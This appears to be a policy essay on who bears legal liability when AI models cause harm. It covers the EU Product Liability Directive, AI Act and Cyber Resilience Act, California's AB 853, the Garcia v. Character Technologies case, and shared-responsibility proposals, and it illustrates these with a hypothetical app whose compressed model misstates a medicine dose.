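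The directive classifies software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. The integrator is liable for a defective component as well as for its own work.

Suppose an app summarizes a user's note and changes a 5 mg dose of medicine to 50 mg. The user follows the summary and ends up in hospital. If a court finds the app defective, the team has to pay compensation, even if the error came from the model.

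The volunteer who compressed the model would probably owe no compensation, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the injured person can claim compensation from the company.

The position of the large company that trained Example-8B is harder to predict. It released the model for free, but under the directive even a free product can be part of a commercial activity, as it might be if the company released the model to attract customers to its cloud service. But putting free software in an open repository isn't commercial in itself. It is also unclear whether a model counts as open-source software when its developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data and code private.

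If the release was commercial and the model itself was defective, the user could claim the full amount from either the company or the team. If the team paid, it could try to recover money from the company. The company might reply that its original model was fine and that the volunteer's compression caused the error. The team would need results from both versions to answer that.

### Bundling and recommending

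The directive also makes an app's developer responsible for components that it supplies, authorizes or presents as part of its product. Recommending certain brands, or making it technically possible to add a component, isn't enough to make the developer responsible.

The directive gives the example of a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app. Even if the buyer has to download the app from another company's website, the television's maker is liable for defects in the app. An app that downloads an AI model the first time it runs looks like a very similar case.

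| How the app offers the model | Is its developer liable for a defect in the model? |
|---|---|
| Ships it in the installer | Yes |
| Presents it as part of the app, but downloads it later | Probably |
| Recommends it among several models that users can add | Probably not |
| Lets users load any model file | Probably not |

The team therefore can't escape liability by moving its default model out of the installer. It might escape liability by replacing the default with a long list of models, but that would probably leave users worse off. A user who then picked a free, non-commercial model from the list might have nobody to claim against.

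### Is a wrong answer a defect?

The user with the wrong dose has suffered physical injury, which the directive covers. But under the directive, information such as media files and e-books is not a product, so the team could argue that its summary was only information.

A 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice would give it some support. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court decided that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

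An AI summary differs because the app's software generated the mistake, whereas the newspaper printed words that a person had written. Under the directive, manufacturers also remain liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Holding the note-taking app's manufacturer liable seems the better reading, but a court would have to decide.

Warnings would give the team only limited protection. The directive judges a product by the safety the public can reasonably expect, and a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. "AI can make mistakes" is a sensible notice, but it probably won't excuse an app that regularly changes doses.

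Most people would struggle to prove a defect inside a language model. If the user's claim is plausible, a court can order the team to disclose its evidence and must presume a defect if the team refuses. The court must also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that a defect is likely. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* notes that a breach of the AI Act could also lead to a presumption of defect. That matters mostly for high-risk systems, since the act sets few safety rules for ordinary apps.

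The team's saved tests would therefore be useful in court. They could show that the app copied doses correctly in hundreds of notes, but also that the team knew about the problem and released the app anyway.

In most cases the team can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. It can't rely on its own ignorance, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone. The defence would be much harder to use if another integrator had published poor results for the same file.

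### Harms that all three laws miss

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the data is used even partly for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination aren't enough by themselves for a claim.

Suppose the app summarizes a freelancer's notes and reports that a client accepted a €4,000 offer when the client had refused it. The freelancer turns down other work and loses the money.

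| What happens | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in the model file destroys family photos | No specific duty for this app | Covered from December 2027; reporting duties already apply | Covered, unless the owner can restore them free of charge |
| A false summary leads to an overdose | No accuracy rule for this app | Not a security flaw | Injury covered, but a court must accept the summary as a defect |
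| A false summary costs a freelancer €4,000 | No accuracy rule for this app | Not a security flaw | Financial loss not covered |
| The app tells a pupil that nobody died at Tiananmen | No accuracy rule for this app | Not a security flaw | No covered harm |

A dishonest answer can therefore cause damage without breaching any of the three laws. The freelancer may still have a remedy under national contract law if the app didn't do what the team promised. EU consumer law also requires paid digital products to be of normal quality and fit for their purpose. A consumer could usually demand a fix or a price reduction, but getting back part of the €20 price would cover little of a large loss, and someone who bought the app for work may not count as a consumer.

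The freelancer could also try to prove that the team was negligent. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made such cases easier. Bird & Bird explains that claims based on fault now depend on each country's law, where fault is generally harder to prove than a product defect.

Some of this gap is reasonable. If every false sentence led to strict liability, nobody could sell a chatbot, and a pupil who reads one wrong answer has no obvious financial claim. But a government could require developers of education or health apps to test for false answers and publish the results, even when no individual can sue over a particular answer.

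### What the laws relax for small firms

None of the three laws exempts a company just because it is small. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act mostly reduce paperwork.

| Law | What it relaxes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Simpler documentation and quality management for high-risk systems; lower maximum fines | The safety requirements themselves |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Simpler documentation; no fine for missing the 24-hour warning | Security, support and the duty to report |
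| Product Liability Directive | Small software suppliers may ask integrators to waive claims against them | An integrator's full liability to the injured person |

The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies use the simpler quality-management rules that previously applied only to the very smallest. They also extend the simplified documentation to somewhat larger companies. The trade association ACT had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. Its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomes the amendments for addressing several of its members' concerns. DLA Piper cautions that simplified documents don't lower the standard companies must meet.

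The Product Liability Directive gives the team almost no protection. Its one concession protects small companies that supply software to others, such as a three-person business that sells compressed models, if their customers agree to the waiver. As an integrator, the team can't cap or exclude its liability in its terms of use. One serious injury could cost more than the app has ever earned, so the team should ask about insurance before it starts selling.

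### California's rule for sites that host models

California has put a duty on the sites that distribute models, which the three EU laws barely regulate in this example. AB 853, adopted in October 2025, amends the state's AI Transparency Act. Under the amendment, websites and apps that let Californians download a generative AI system's weights or source code must not knowingly offer a system that fails to put the required disclosures into the content it creates. As enacted, the duty starts on 1 January 2027.

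The disclosures are hidden data in images, video and audio that identify the AI system and when it made the content. They help people trace a fake photo, but they don't show whether a model is safe or truthful. The disclosure rules don't cover text, so AB 853 wouldn't require Hugging Face to check anything before hosting Example-8B.

The rule could still affect small integrators, because an app that offers a downloadable image model might itself count as a hosting platform. The definition includes applications, whether free or paid. The app's developer should check for the disclosures before listing a model.

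Hosts may also find it hard to tell whether a model complies. The code that marks an image model's output may be in the program around the model, so someone who downloads the weights can run them without it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* describes this problem for open models. Because hosts are liable only for what they do knowingly, they may have little reason to look closely. A clearer rule would require them to run a simple test on popular models.

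### Google and the Character.AI case

American courts have also considered whether a company that supplies AI technology can be liable for someone else's app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the app's chatbots, died by suicide. She also sued Google, because former Google engineers had founded Character Technologies and, she alleged, Google had contributed the underlying technology.

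Google replied that it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to continue. She accepted that Character.AI could be a product for claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

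At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so the judge did not decide that Google was responsible. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with the mother and several other families on terms they didn't publish, so no jury tested the argument about Google. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

The argument would be weaker against the company behind Example-8B, which published a file and had no part in building the note-taking app. An injured American user would probably have to show that the model itself was defective. If the company's engineers had helped the team adapt the model, the case would look more like Garcia's. Unfortunately, this means a developer that helps integrators use its model safely may take on more legal risk than one that ignores them.

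### Should responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, argued in July 2026 that whoever controlled the choices that led to a harm should be responsible for it. In his dri.es essay *Responsibility follows control*, he proposes that model developers be responsible for testing and release, distributors for where files come from and whether they are intact, app developers for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

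He compares this to road safety. Manufacturers must build safe cars, and drivers need licences. In many American states, a bar can also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever can prevent a particular kind of harm.

This works well if the note-taking app deletes a user's files. The model may have suggested the deletion, but the team decided whether the app could carry it out without asking the user. The team could have prevented the damage without knowing how the company trained the model.

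Responsibility for the wrong dose is harder to assign. Suppose tests after the accident show that the original model changes one dose in 1,000, while the 4-bit copy changes one in 100. The company controlled the training, the volunteer controlled the compression, and the team chose the copy without testing it on medical notes. Buytaert accepts that several people can share responsibility, but his principle doesn't determine how much each should pay.

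His final list also has no separate category for people who alter a model before passing it on. If the volunteer counts only as a distributor, they must provide an intact file with an accurate history, and a faulty compressed copy can meet that standard. The principle would work better if it also required anyone who changes a model to describe the change and say whether they tested the result.

### Duties at every stage

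Partnership on AI's 2024 guidance, which came out of a workshop with GitHub, spreads the work across more actors. It lists 15 measures and names a main actor for most of them, often with a secondary actor who should "consider, adapt, or support" the measure. It divides safety evaluation as the organization's earlier guidance did, with model developers in the lead.

In the wrong-dose case, this gives three parties a reason to test the model, and any of them might have caught the error. But each could also leave the testing to the others, and the word "support" is too vague to prevent that.

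The guidance also distinguishes deliberate misuse from recklessness, such as using a model without understanding its limits. Most small integrators are much more likely to be reckless than malicious, so they need good documentation and simple tests more than threats of punishment.

Later frameworks have concentrated on the most powerful models. Tse and colleagues limit theirs to open-weight models close to the current frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else. That limit makes sense for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but it excludes an 8-billion-parameter model that misreads prescriptions. Tse and colleagues also point out that a developer's fix works only if integrators adopt it, so a system that relied entirely on model developers would fail too.

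### Can model developers pass on the risk?

If rules apply only to apps, a large company can release a faulty model, benefit from its popularity, and leave thousands of small integrators to pay for the damage. The company could fix the fault for all of them at once, but it has less reason to do so if others pay.

The Product Liability Directive partly allows this. If a court decides that the company released Example-8B outside a commercial activity, the injured user can claim only from the team. The user may also lose out if the team can't pay. For example, a team with €20,000 in the bank would go bankrupt if a court awarded the user €300,000. The directive lets EU countries set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them to.

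The strength of this objection depends on where the fault came from. If the original model changed one dose in 100, the company would be best placed to fix it, and making only the team pay would be unfair. In the example, though, most of the errors appeared after compression. Making the company pay for those would punish it for a file it had never seen, and might discourage it from releasing models at all.

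It makes sense to protect volunteers, because they earn nothing from their work and would probably stop sharing it if one mistake could ruin them. The argument is much weaker for a company that gives away a model to sell computing time or attract customers. The directive's wording seems to allow courts to treat such releases as commercial. An injured person could then claim from the company for faults in the original model, while the team that built the app would remain liable for the app and for the copy of the model it chose.
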